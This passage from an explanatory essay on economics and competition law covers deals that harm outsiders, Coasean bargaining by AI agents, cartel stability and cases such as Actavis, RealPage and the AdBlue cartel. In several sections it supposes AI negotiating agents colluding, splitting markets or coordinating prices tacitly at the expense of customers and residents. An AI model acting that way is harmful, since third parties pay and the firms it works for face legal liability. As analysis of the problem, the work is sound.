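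A sales agent that negotiates with hundreds of customers separately could easily follow this strategy. But Fumagalli and Motta showed in 2006 that it works only if the buyers barely compete with one another. If they compete fiercely, a buyer that hasn't signed can buy cheaply from the newcomer and take business from those that have. Its orders would then be large enough to attract the newcomer on their own. The buyers foresee this, so none of them signs.

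Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) describes the general problem. One party, the organiser, makes offers to several others, and each has to receive at least what it would get by refusing while the rest accept. The organiser's profit is therefore

total surplus − the sum of what each of the others would get by refusing.

If what each party gets by refusing doesn't depend on the other contracts, the organiser does best by maximising total surplus. Otherwise, it can profit by making refusal worse. Suppose the incumbent offers contracts to all three buyers at once, and each expects the other two to sign. The incumbent gains 21 and the buyers lose 30 in total, so total surplus falls by 9. But each buyer would also lose 10 by refusing, so the incumbent's profit is −9 − (−30) = 21. Total surplus here covers only the firms in the model, and any harm to the buyers' own customers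 would be additional. *Industrial Organization Theory* (Boone, 2018), a lecture course on such contracts, also covers takeover bids, licences and the sale of nuclear weapons.

Externalities can also delay a deal. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu (1995) studied a seller with one item and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if a certain competitor gets it. They found that the sale may not happen until shortly before the deadline, even if everyone knows what the item is worth to everyone else. One reason may be free riding, since two manufacturers who both want to keep a patent from a third would each prefer the other to pay for it.

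The paradox of vote trading, which William Riker and Steven Brams described in 1973, is a starker case. Suppose three council members represent the North, East and South wards, and each wants two projects for their own ward. Each project benefits its own ward by 4 and harms each of the other two by 3. A project needs two votes, so none passes without a trade. If North and East each vote for one of the other's projects, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1, while South loses 6.

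| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and East trade | +1 | +1 | −6 |
| East and South trade | −6 | +1 | +1 |
| North and South trade | +1 | −6 | +1 |
| All three trades | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Each trade makes both traders better off, but after three trades every ward is worse off than if nobody had traded. A member who refused to trade on principle would do even worse, getting −6 from the trade between the other two. An agent acting for any one ward would recommend trading each time, and it would be right if it considered only its own ward's next deal.

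### Could the customers pay the firms to stop?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that people harmed by an activity can bargain with those who cause the harm. The hauliers gain 6 points from the split and their customers lose 12, so both groups would be better off than under the split if the customers paid the hauliers between 6 and 12 points to serve everyone. With a payment of 9, the hauliers would have 33 points instead of 30, and the customers would lose 9 instead of 12.

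If the customers instead had a right to a choice of haulier, the firms would have to buy their consent. They would offer at most 6, the customers would want at least 12, and the split would not happen. Under ideal conditions, with free bargaining and enforceable contracts, the firms therefore serve everyone whoever holds the right. The right only determines who ends up richer. (Competition law may forbid the split outright, a question for the next section.)

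Even under these conditions, paying the firms could lead two hauliers who had never thought of splitting the region to threaten to do so just to collect the 9 points.

Coase's remedy also requires the outsiders to exist when the parties sign. Aghion and Bolton's contract earns the buyer and the incumbent a combined 2/32 and costs the rival 3/32, so a payment from the rival between those amounts would stop it. But the buyer and the incumbent sign before any rival has appeared, so no rival can offer the payment.

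### The case for bargaining by AI agents

Coase did not expect such deals to be common, because bargaining is expensive. A thousand customers would have to find one another, agree on what the split costs them, collect the money and make sure the hauliers kept their word. Economists call these expenses transaction costs.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. An agent can learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance, and it can run many negotiations at once without getting tired. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to mobilise, negotiate and verify at low cost for the people they represent. Neither claim is specifically about outsiders. Shahidi and colleagues start from Coase's older theory of why firms exist, and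 they point out that agents can also create externalities. For example, when AI makes job applications almost effortless, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right candidate.

Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies the idea directly to outsiders. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, so their agent quotes a high price for diesel lorries to use their street. A delivery lorry's agent can pay the residents a clean-air fee or take another route. If someone is on the way to hospital, the agents drop the price at once.

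Krier expects agents to help most where many people each lose a little. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price. The hauliers' customers could do the same. He also thinks automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, could replace many lawsuits.

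Copyright licensing may be an early test of whether agents' deals harm outsiders. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, one of them reportedly worth more than $250 million. They propose that individual creators also make such deals, with AI agents negotiating access, attribution and payment for them. But they expect these agents to miscoordinate, get into conflicts and collude, and want institutions to supervise them.

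Collusion is also a problem for the wider argument, because easy bargaining helps the hauliers agree on a split as well as helping their customers organise against it. The hauliers have the simpler task, since they need only one agreement between two parties.

### Free riders and holdouts

People may not want to pay for a coalition even if it can form quickly. If one point is worth £1,000, the split costs 1,000 customers £12 each and brings the firms £6,000. If everyone else contributes £9 to stop the split, a customer who contributes nothing saves £9 and is still protected.

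A conditional contract is the usual answer. Each customer's agent promises £9, and the promise takes effect only if at least 900 sign. For any one customer there are then three possibilities:

- If fewer than 899 others sign, the deal fails whatever this customer does.
- If exactly 899 others sign, this customer's signature saves the deal, and signing brings £12 − £9 = £3.
- If 900 or more others sign, the deal goes through anyway, and signing costs £9.

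A customer gains from signing only if their signature is more than three times as likely to be decisive as to be superfluous. With 1,000 customers acting independently, that would be unusual. If the contract required all 1,000 signatures, none would be superfluous, but one refusal would block the deal, so every customer could hold out for better terms. Agents that always joined would solve the problem, but each customer would rather own an agent that let the others pay.

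Krier suggests a bargaining club to deal with holdouts when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest amount they would accept, software turns the entries into a single offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier says owners then gain nothing by exaggerating.

That claim is doubtful if the owners differ. Suppose the building would cost three owners £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000, and would bring the developer £120,000. It should go ahead, because the total harm is only £90,000. If every owner must receive the same amount and none may lose, the developer has to pay each of them £60,000, or £180,000 in total, and gives up. The third owner's figure also sets the payment for all three, so that owner has a reason to exaggerate. If the owners share £90,000 equally, the third owner loses £30,000. Paying each owner the figure they entered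 gives them all a reason to inflate it. This problem is related to the one Myerson and Satterthwaite found with one buyer and one seller, and faster software doesn't remove it.

Krier's second safeguard is a recurring fee on the amount each person claims. It would discourage exaggerated claims, but the family with the asthmatic child would pay a high fee for an honest one.

A compensation scheme also has to establish who is affected. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person may create many false identities and that agents will make this harder to detect. If a street's residents receive clean-air fees, for example, one person could pose as several residents and collect several payments.

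### Disputed rights and coalitions that fall apart

Customers can't bargain with the firms over the split until everybody knows which side has to pay the other. Krier accepts this, and regards the starting allocation of rights as a constitutional choice, best based on existing law and changed democratically. He also grants that the allocation can affect the outcome as well as the distribution of money. For example, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory gains from it. For some community decisions, Krier would give everyone an equal vote instead of basing the outcome on how much people will pay.

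People may also disagree about the size of the harm. If the customers believed the split would cost them only 5, they would not offer the 6 needed to stop it, even though they would actually lose 12. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that Coase's approach falters under this kind of uncertainty and disagreement. Taxing harm is difficult for a similar reason, because the tax authority has to know how large it is.

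With three or more parties, there may be no stable agreement. Game theorists define the core as the set of outcomes that no group of parties can improve on by making its own arrangements. Suppose the three wards agree to stop trading votes, so that each gets 0. North and East could leave this agreement and gain 1 each. Side payments wouldn't create a stable agreement either. Any two wards can secure at least 2 points together, so a stable agreement would have to give every pair at least 2. The three pairs' totals would add up to at least 6, but this counts each ward twice, so the wards would need at least 3 points in total. Their projects cost more than they bring in, so the total can never exceed 0, and the core is empty.

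Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed in 1981 that Coase's conclusion can fail with three parties even if bargaining costs nothing. Their example has an empty core, meaning that under any deal, some group could do better by itself. Faster agents might only break and remake their alliances more quickly. The hauliers and their customers don't have this problem if one agent speaks for all the customers, because with a payment of 9 no group can do better by itself.

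### Incentives that remain when bargaining is free

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make a broader objection. They model competing firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm in the sector loses some sales. A firm keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, so firms automate more than is good for their combined profits.

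Let s be the saving per automated task, ℓ the spending that the sector loses, N the number of firms and k a measure of how quickly further automation gets harder. If M firms agree to maximise their combined profit and the others act alone, each of the M automates a share

(s − Mℓ/N)/k

of its tasks. With M = 1, this is what a firm does without any agreement.

In one of their illustrations there are seven firms, and the wage for a task is 1. AI does the task for 0.30, so s = 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the sector's products, which makes ℓ = 0.35. With k = 1, the formula gives:

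| Firms in the agreement | Share of tasks that each member automates |
|---|---|
| 1 (no agreement) | 65% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | 35% |

Only an agreement among all seven reaches the level that is best for the firms together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why such an agreement won't form. A firm gains by breaking it, whatever the others do. The harm is spread over so many firms that no single pair has much reason to negotiate. Rivals can't observe how much a firm automates. A firm that has automated can't easily undo it. They conclude that incentives are the obstacle and that free negotiation would not remove it.

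That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a transaction cost. Shahidi and colleagues include the cost of monitoring compliance, so a binding contract would be more practical if agents could verify a rival's automation at low cost. But monitoring wouldn't remove another obstacle in the model, which is that a firm can gain more by staying out of the agreement. In units of one wage per task, automation adds 0.061 to each firm's profit if all seven cooperate. If one stays out while the other six cut back to 40%, that firm gains 0.091 and the six gain 0.048 each. The six could threaten to abandon the agreement unless everyone joins, but the threat is hard to believe because they would gain only 0.016 each without it.

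Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for severance pay. This would reduce layoffs and make up for some of the lost spending, but most of the harm they study falls on rival firms, which take no part in bargaining between a company and its staff. Their argument is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. They favour a tax on automation, which a later section compares with other protections.

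### Deals that help outsiders

Some agreements benefit outsiders, even if neither party cares about them. The clearest case is a manufacturer and a shop that each add their own mark-up. Suppose customers buy 12 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 2 to make. If the manufacturer sets its price per unit and the shop then sets its own, each to maximize its own profit, the manufacturer charges the shop 7 and the shop charges customers 9.50. If they negotiate a package instead, the shop can pay 2 per unit plus a fixed fee, and its most profitable price for customers is then 7.

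| | Separate prices | Package with a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the shop | 9.50 | 7.00 |
| Units sold | 2.5 | 5 |
| Joint surplus of manufacturer and shop | 18.75 | 25.00 |
| Customers' gain | 3.13 | 12.50 |

Any fee between 12.50 and 18.75 makes both firms better off. At a fee of 15, for example, the manufacturer gets 15 instead of 12.50 and the shop gets 10 instead of 6.25. The customers gain more than the two firms combined.

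Unlike the hauliers, who compete, a manufacturer and a shop need each other. Agreements between firms at successive stages of supply often remove a mark-up, while agreements between competitors often add one. This is only a rule of thumb. Aghion and Bolton's contract is also between a seller and its buyer and also combines a price with a second payment, yet it keeps cheaper rivals out.

An agreement among competitors can also help some outsiders. If all seven firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example cut automation from 65% to 35% of tasks, their profits rise and workers' income goes up from 54.5% to 75.5% of its original level. But output stays the same in the basic model, so the extra spending raises prices. Customers with no job in the sector would pay more, and a single figure for "outsiders" would hide that workers gained while these customers lost.

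The parties also have no reason to do more for outsiders than suits themselves, as with the hauliers who won't stop loading at night. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same thing when they reverse their main assumption. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs and spent more, each firm would get only a fraction of the extra sales its automation created, so all of them would automate too little. They think this is unlikely for now, because workers displaced in past waves suffered large and lasting losses of income.

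## When is a deal between agents collusion?

A deal can harm outsiders without being collusion, and the payoffs alone don't show whether it is. In each of the three invented deals below, both parties gain 3 points and outsiders lose 12.

| Deal | Parties | Who loses 12 | Usual position in competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at night | Hauliers A and B | Residents who lose sleep | No objection |
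| Buy all fuel from one supplier for three years | Haulier A and a fuel company | Other fuel companies and their customers | Unlawful only if it shuts out enough competition |
| Split the customer areas | Hauliers A and B | Customers of both | Unlawful in itself |

Night deliveries, like the night-time loading in the first section, don't weaken competition between A and B. An agent that checked its deals only against competition law would therefore approve the night deliveries, and the residents would have to rely on noise limits, planning conditions or a nuisance claim.

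The fuel contract is a restrictive deal between a buyer and a seller, like the exclusive contracts in the previous section. American courts judge such contracts by the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. In the EU, a 2022 regulation exempts most of them if neither company has more than 30% of its market.

When rivals split a market between them, the deal is a cartel, an agreement not to compete. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a US Supreme Court case, concerned two companies that prepared law graduates for the bar exam. One withdrew from Georgia and licensed its course materials to the other. In return, the other agreed to stay out of the rest of the country and pay $100 per student plus a share of revenue. The price of the course in Georgia rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face, so courts did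 not have to weigh its benefits.

Whether a harmful deal is collusion depends on whether the harm comes from weaker competition. An agreement can therefore be collusion even if it helps some outsiders. Suppose delivery firms A and B agree not to offer night deliveries. The residents sleep better, but shops that want goods before opening time lose a service the firms might have competed to provide. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, environmental and social benefits can count in favour of such an agreement, but generally only if the people who benefit are largely the same as the customers, so the residents' better sleep might not count.

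### How a second issue removes a conflict

Rivals often disagree about how to restrict competition, and this can protect their customers. A patent dispute is one example. A brand-name drug maker earns 100 a year as the only seller. If a generic company enters the market, the brand-name maker earns 40 and the generic company earns 20. The generic company argues that the brand-name maker's patent is invalid, the brand-name maker sues, and their agents try to settle.

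If the agents negotiate only the date of entry, they have nothing to trade, because each year of delay gains the brand 60 and costs the generic 20. Their joint profit is 100 in a year without the generic and 60 in a year with it, so each year of delay adds 40. If the brand can pay the generic to delay, any payment between 20 and 60 a year makes both better off. Patients and insurers lose because they keep paying the monopoly price.

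Suppose the patent has ten years left, a court is equally likely to uphold or reject it, and legal costs are negligible.

| Outcome over ten years | Brand | Generic | Years of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case, on average | 700 | 100 | 5 |
| Entry after five years, no payment | 700 | 100 | 5 |
| No entry, payment of 200 | 800 | 200 | 0 |

Without a payment, the brand-name company refuses any entry date before the end of year five, and the generic company refuses any later one, so they can only agree on that date. This gives buyers as many years of competition as a court case would have given them on average, while a deal with a payment gives them none.

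The U.S. Supreme Court considered a settlement of this type in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay, which sold the drug AndroGel, had sued two generic drug makers, Actavis and Paddock, over its patent. In 2006, Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to urologists. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. Paddock made similar promises for $12 million, and its partner Par did so for $60 million.

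The companies described the money as payment for services such as the promotion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American competition law, alleged that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying for the delay. Adding an issue to a negotiation can therefore make a side payment possible and also disguise it.

The Court voted five to three to let the FTC pursue its case. It gave the example of a patent that brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years to run. Most of that $500 million would go to consumers through lower prices if the challenger won, but the two companies can share it if the brand pays the challenger to stay away. The Court did not presume that such payments are unlawful, because a payment may only reflect saved legal costs or the fair value of a service. Lower courts therefore have to apply the rule of reason. The companies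 can still settle on an earlier entry date without a payment.

The size of an unexplained payment is evidence of how weak the patent is. In the invented example, a brand whose patent has a probability p of surviving in court would pay up to 600 × (1 − p) for ten years without the generic, which is 60 if the patent has a 90% chance and 300 if it has a 50% chance. The Court called a large unexplained payment a "workable surrogate for a patent's weakness", which spares judges from retrying the patent dispute. A company with an extremely valuable patent might also pay a lot to avoid a small risk, but the majority answered that the payment would still buy protection from possible competition.

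In his dissent, Chief Justice Roberts thought the only question was whether Solvay had obtained more than a valid patent would give it. It had not, since the generics could enter five years early. The two opinions use different baselines. In the example, ten years without competition is no more than a valid patent allows, but twice what the brand could expect from an uncertain one. Roberts also feared that companies would settle fewer patent cases.

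Solvay could secure its position by paying a few companies because American drug law gives later challengers less reason to come forward. Only the first challenger gets 180 days as the sole generic on the market, which can be worth several hundred million dollars. Later challengers have less to win and usually face a delay of about 30 months if the brand sues them.

The hauliers could use the same technique. If A's half of the region were much richer than B's, B would refuse the split unless it got something in return, but A could let B load first at the depot or pay for the yard. A competition authority that saw only the depot contract would find nothing odd about it.

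### Keeping a deal that no court will enforce

B can't sue A for breaking an illegal agreement, so the split lasts only as long as both hauliers prefer to keep it. Suppose each earns 7 points a year with the split and 4 without it. If A secretly took customers in B's area as well, it would earn 12 in the first year. B would then end the split for good, leaving A with 4 a year.

Let δ (delta) be the present value of one point that arrives a year later. It is below 1 because firms prefer money now and because the business may not last. Cheating brings A an extra 5 points once and costs it 3 points in every later year. Those later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today, so A keeps to the split if

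5 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 5/8.

The general condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

Fast software can make this condition much easier to meet. If δ is 0.5 for a year and B takes a year to react to cheating, the split fails. If B's agent notices the cheating and retaliates within a day, the relevant δ is the daily one, about 0.998. All three profits shrink in proportion to the shorter period, so the threshold remains 0.625 and the split easily holds.

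The condition assumes that B can see what A does and would retaliate forever. It shows only that a cartel can last once it exists. Competing every year is also stable, as are many other arrangements, so the firms still have to settle on one. Agents that can send each other messages can do this more easily.

Rivals that meet in several markets have another way to deter each other from cheating on a collusive deal. Suppose δ is 0.65, and A and B could collude in two regions, with cheating more tempting in the southern one.

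| | North | South | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive profit | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Collusive profit | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Deviation profit | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Lowest δ at which collusion holds | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

If the firms treat the regions separately, they can collude only in the north. If cheating in either region ends cooperation in both, a firm that cheats may as well do so in both at once. It then gains 9 points once but loses 6 points a year, which is not worth it at a δ of 0.65. The firms can therefore collude in both regions, because the loss from ending cooperation in the north is more than enough to deter cheating there, and the excess makes up for the shortfall in the south.

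Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact across markets helps firms collude. Neubauer (1999), discussing their model, explains that pooling makes no difference if the firms and the markets are identical, because doubling every profit leaves the ratio unchanged. If costs differ, each firm can take the markets in which it is stronger as its "sphere of influence". Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, extended the model to firms that can enter and leave markets, and found that such firms can collude by staying out of each other's territories, as the two hauliers do.

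The threat of ending a lawful contract can also deter cheating. Suppose the hauliers renew their depot arrangement every year, and it is worth 8 points a year to each. If cheating in the south ended that arrangement too, the lowest δ for the south alone would fall from 0.70 to (22 − 15)/(22 − 4), or 0.39. But B would also lose 8 points a year by ending it, so A may doubt that B would do so.

### A cartel over the size of a tank

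Rivals can collude on technical terms without discussing prices. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by selective catalytic reduction, which uses a fluid called AdBlue to break down nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills, but it takes up space and costs money. A manufacturer that competed on cleaner exhaust or fewer refills would have a reason to fit a larger tank.

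According to a letter from the competition department in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and the distances between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue they assumed a car would use. The Commission objected that this could limit customers' choice and discourage manufacturers from cleaning exhaust better than the rules required.

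The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). All three companies admitted taking part, but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. McHugh and Cassert, in *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*, write that these were the Commission's first collusion fines for holding back technology. Because of this novelty, the Commission reduced the fines by 20%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The Commission did not examine whether the cars met emission standards. Companies can break competition law by agreeing not to do better than the legal minimum.

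The manufacturers had cooperated on much else, and the Commission's letter lists what the competition department decided not to investigate further.

| Subject | Reasons for taking no action |
|---|---|
| A standard AdBlue filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, and there is no sign that cleaning suffers |
| A joint software platform for dosing | Each manufacturer sets it up for its own models |
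| Joint work on liquid SCR systems | Each remains free to develop other technology |
| Minimum quality for certain parts | Each remains free to demand more |
| Planning a refill network | The companies share only anonymous, combined data on demand |
| A common position on future emission laws | It is limited to influencing legislation |

In several of these cases, a company could still offer its customers something better than the common standard. Whether a company can do so is a useful test for agents negotiating technical terms. The wording of a clause is not enough to tell, because "at least 10 litres" lets a company offer a bigger tank, while "at least €10" stops it from charging less.

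People who breathe exhaust fumes may have suffered more from the cartel than car buyers did, but the legal objection was about competition between manufacturers. If a company had chosen a small tank on its own, the same people would have breathed the same fumes, and competition law would not have helped them.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they treat price fixing and market division between rivals as unreasonable without further inquiry. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include fixing prices, limiting technical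 development and sharing markets. Prohibited agreements are void, but Article 101(3) exempts agreements that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place.

Neither law requires a signed contract. American courts look for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", a phrase from a 1984 Supreme Court case. A concerted practice in the EU can be looser, since rivals need only have some contact and knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Both systems allow a company to watch its rivals and adapt to them independently.

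Applied to the hauliers' agents, the rules lead roughly to these results:

| What the agents do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes the split and B accepts | Agreement | Agreement |
| A announces that it will leave the south, and B silently leaves the north | A court can infer an agreement | Probably a concerted practice |
| A proposes the split and B refuses | No agreement, but the FTC can act against the invitation | No agreement if B clearly rejects it |
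| Each sees the other staying away and does the same, without any contact | Lawful by itself | Lawful by itself |

Refused offers matter because negotiating programs make many of them. An agent that starts with its favourite package and works down, as MiCRO does, would propose the split in its first message. The FTC has treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act, even when the other company did not accept. In 2010, for example, it accused the van-rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices.

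### Whose agreement is it?

American law largely settles whether programs can form ordinary contracts. Under the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the program's actions are legally attributable to the person being bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing.

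A cartel agreement is not enforceable as a contract, but the companies behind it can still be liable. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it is for an employee or an outside consultant working under its direction. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the collusion and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A company that rents its negotiating agent from a software provider might face the same test.

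American law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and a company can be criminally liable for a cartel that an employee joined against instructions. The outcome is less clear if two firms tell their programs only to maximise profit, and the programs divide the customers between them. The messages may look like a conspiracy, but no human made a conscious commitment to anything. A court could attribute the programs' exchange to the firms or decide that a conspiracy requires human intent. The first hauliers in this position would have little precedent to rely on.

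### Rivals that use the same software

Rivals can also coordinate through an intermediary without contacting each other. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used. Its operator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and changed the software to apply it. The Court held that national courts may presume an agency took part in the collusion if it knew of the message. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities, or did something else inconsistent with taking part, such as consistently granting larger discounts.

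The largest American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products based their recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. It also alleges that the products included "guardrails", rules that could override the model and tended to push rents up. Each landlord signed a contract only with RealPage, but the Department argued that the landlords had nevertheless agreed to share sensitive information and, by adopting software they knew would align their prices, to coordinate pricing. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed strategy at RealPage's user meetings.

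RealPage settled in November 2025. Under the settlement:

- The software may not normally use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be able to reject a recommendation and must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
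- Any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor supervises the company for three years.

The judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina is continuing its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In July 2026, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, became the fifth defendant to settle (Mondaq, *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*). Its proposed settlement also bans it from attending RealPage's meetings of competing landlords.

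Tenants have also sued. In October, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Monterose's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (2026). Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 landlords are paying. The landlords deny breaking the law, and the tenants' case against RealPage continues.

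The Willow Bridge settlement contains no admission, so it proves neither the facts nor the legal theory. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* nevertheless presents it as a finding by the Department that businesses "opted into collusion" by adopting the pricing software. Appeal courts also disagree about how to treat shared pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels, holding that their separate licences for the same program did not restrain trade. Crowell reports that the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels in the summer of 2026.

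### The new state laws

California and New York have passed laws specifically about shared algorithms. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. New York's took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only rented homes. The table summarises the provisions from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, a copy of the California code, and the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025).

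| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | Anything that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term | Anything that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other lease terms |
| What is unlawful? | Using or distributing it as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendations | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other terms on the basis of its recommendations, or helping landlords agree not to compete |
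| Is proof that rivals agreed necessary? | Yes for conspiracy, no for coercion | Not against a landlord that follows the recommendations |

Both laws cover more than prices. California's "commercial terms" include the level of service, availability and output. If the two hauliers used a common bargaining service that used data from both to suggest who should serve which area, it might fall under this definition. Using the same language model would probably not be enough, because the software must also use competitor data.

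An early version of the California bill would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. Legislators dropped that ban (Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses*, 2025) but made it easier to bring a case. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Morgan Lewis describes the federal standard as stricter on this point.

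New York goes further and treats a landlord's use of the recommendations as an unlawful agreement. According to JD Supra, RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The state asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, according to Multifamily Dive, arguing that such algorithms can let landlords charge much higher rents than they could in a competitive market.

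### Should tacit collusion be unlawful?

Tacit collusion costs the hauliers' customers as much as a signed deal, but the rule still requires an agreement or, in the EU, at least some contact. The FTC tried to use its broader powers against petrol-additive makers whose parallel practices it thought weakened competition. An appeal court overturned the order in 1984 because the FTC had shown neither an agreement nor other oppressive conduct.

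The law professor Donald Turner defended the present rule in 1962. He argued that a company with few competitors can't help considering how they will react, and that a court could hardly order it to ignore them. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, because he thought that firms could choose not to collude tacitly and that penalties would give them a reason not to. But as a judge in 2015, Posner applied the rule and decided in favour of mobile-phone companies whose text-message prices had risen together.

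Algorithms add a new argument for prohibition, because an investigator can give a program invented prices and record how it responds, while a manager's decision can't be rerun with different facts. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. A program that raises its price whenever its rival does, and starts a long price war after any cut, would be a candidate for the ban. A judge could then order a company to stop using a particular program, and would no longer have to tell it to ignore its rivals.

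Useful and harmful programs can behave alike. A program that matches every price cut within seconds gives its customers a lower price at once, but it also leaves the rival with almost nothing to gain from cutting prices. The same effect stabilised the hauliers' split when B's agent could react within a day. A broad ban could stop companies from responding to real competition, while a narrow one would be easy to design around. It also matters how often independent programs learn to collude, and a later section describes the experiments.

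Negotiating agents exchange messages, so they will not always raise this problem. If A's agent writes that it will leave the south in return for the north, and B's agent agrees, the collusion is explicit even if neither firm asked for it. Tacit collusion is more likely when the agents discuss only the depot and divide the customers without mentioning them.

New York's law may already cover some programs that work alone. It does not require the data to be confidential or the software to have more than one user. If a landlord's own program gathers two rivals' advertised rents and recommends a rent, it arguably "collects" prices from them under the law. On that reading, a landlord could break the law by following the program's advice, without any contact with a competitor.

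## Do negotiators consider people who are not at the table?

Competition law doesn't protect the depot's neighbours from lorries at night, so their sleep may depend on whether the negotiators consider them.

Business schools teach negotiators to look for "win-win" agreements, in which both sides gain. In 1997 James Gillespie and Max Bazerman pointed out that these gains can come at the expense of somebody who is not at the table. They called this "parasitic integration", integration being the textbook word for finding trades that benefit both sides. Bazerman also calls it "parasitic value creation". *Dealmaking*, an article by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes it as negotiators' common tendency to focus so much on benefits for those at the table that they overlook the harm to others. Collusion, cheating and theft are forms of parasitic value creation.

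Bazerman thinks negotiators can accept a deal that harms someone if it adds value for society as a whole, which amounts to raising total surplus. The hauliers' split doesn't raise total surplus.

### A price rise at one remove

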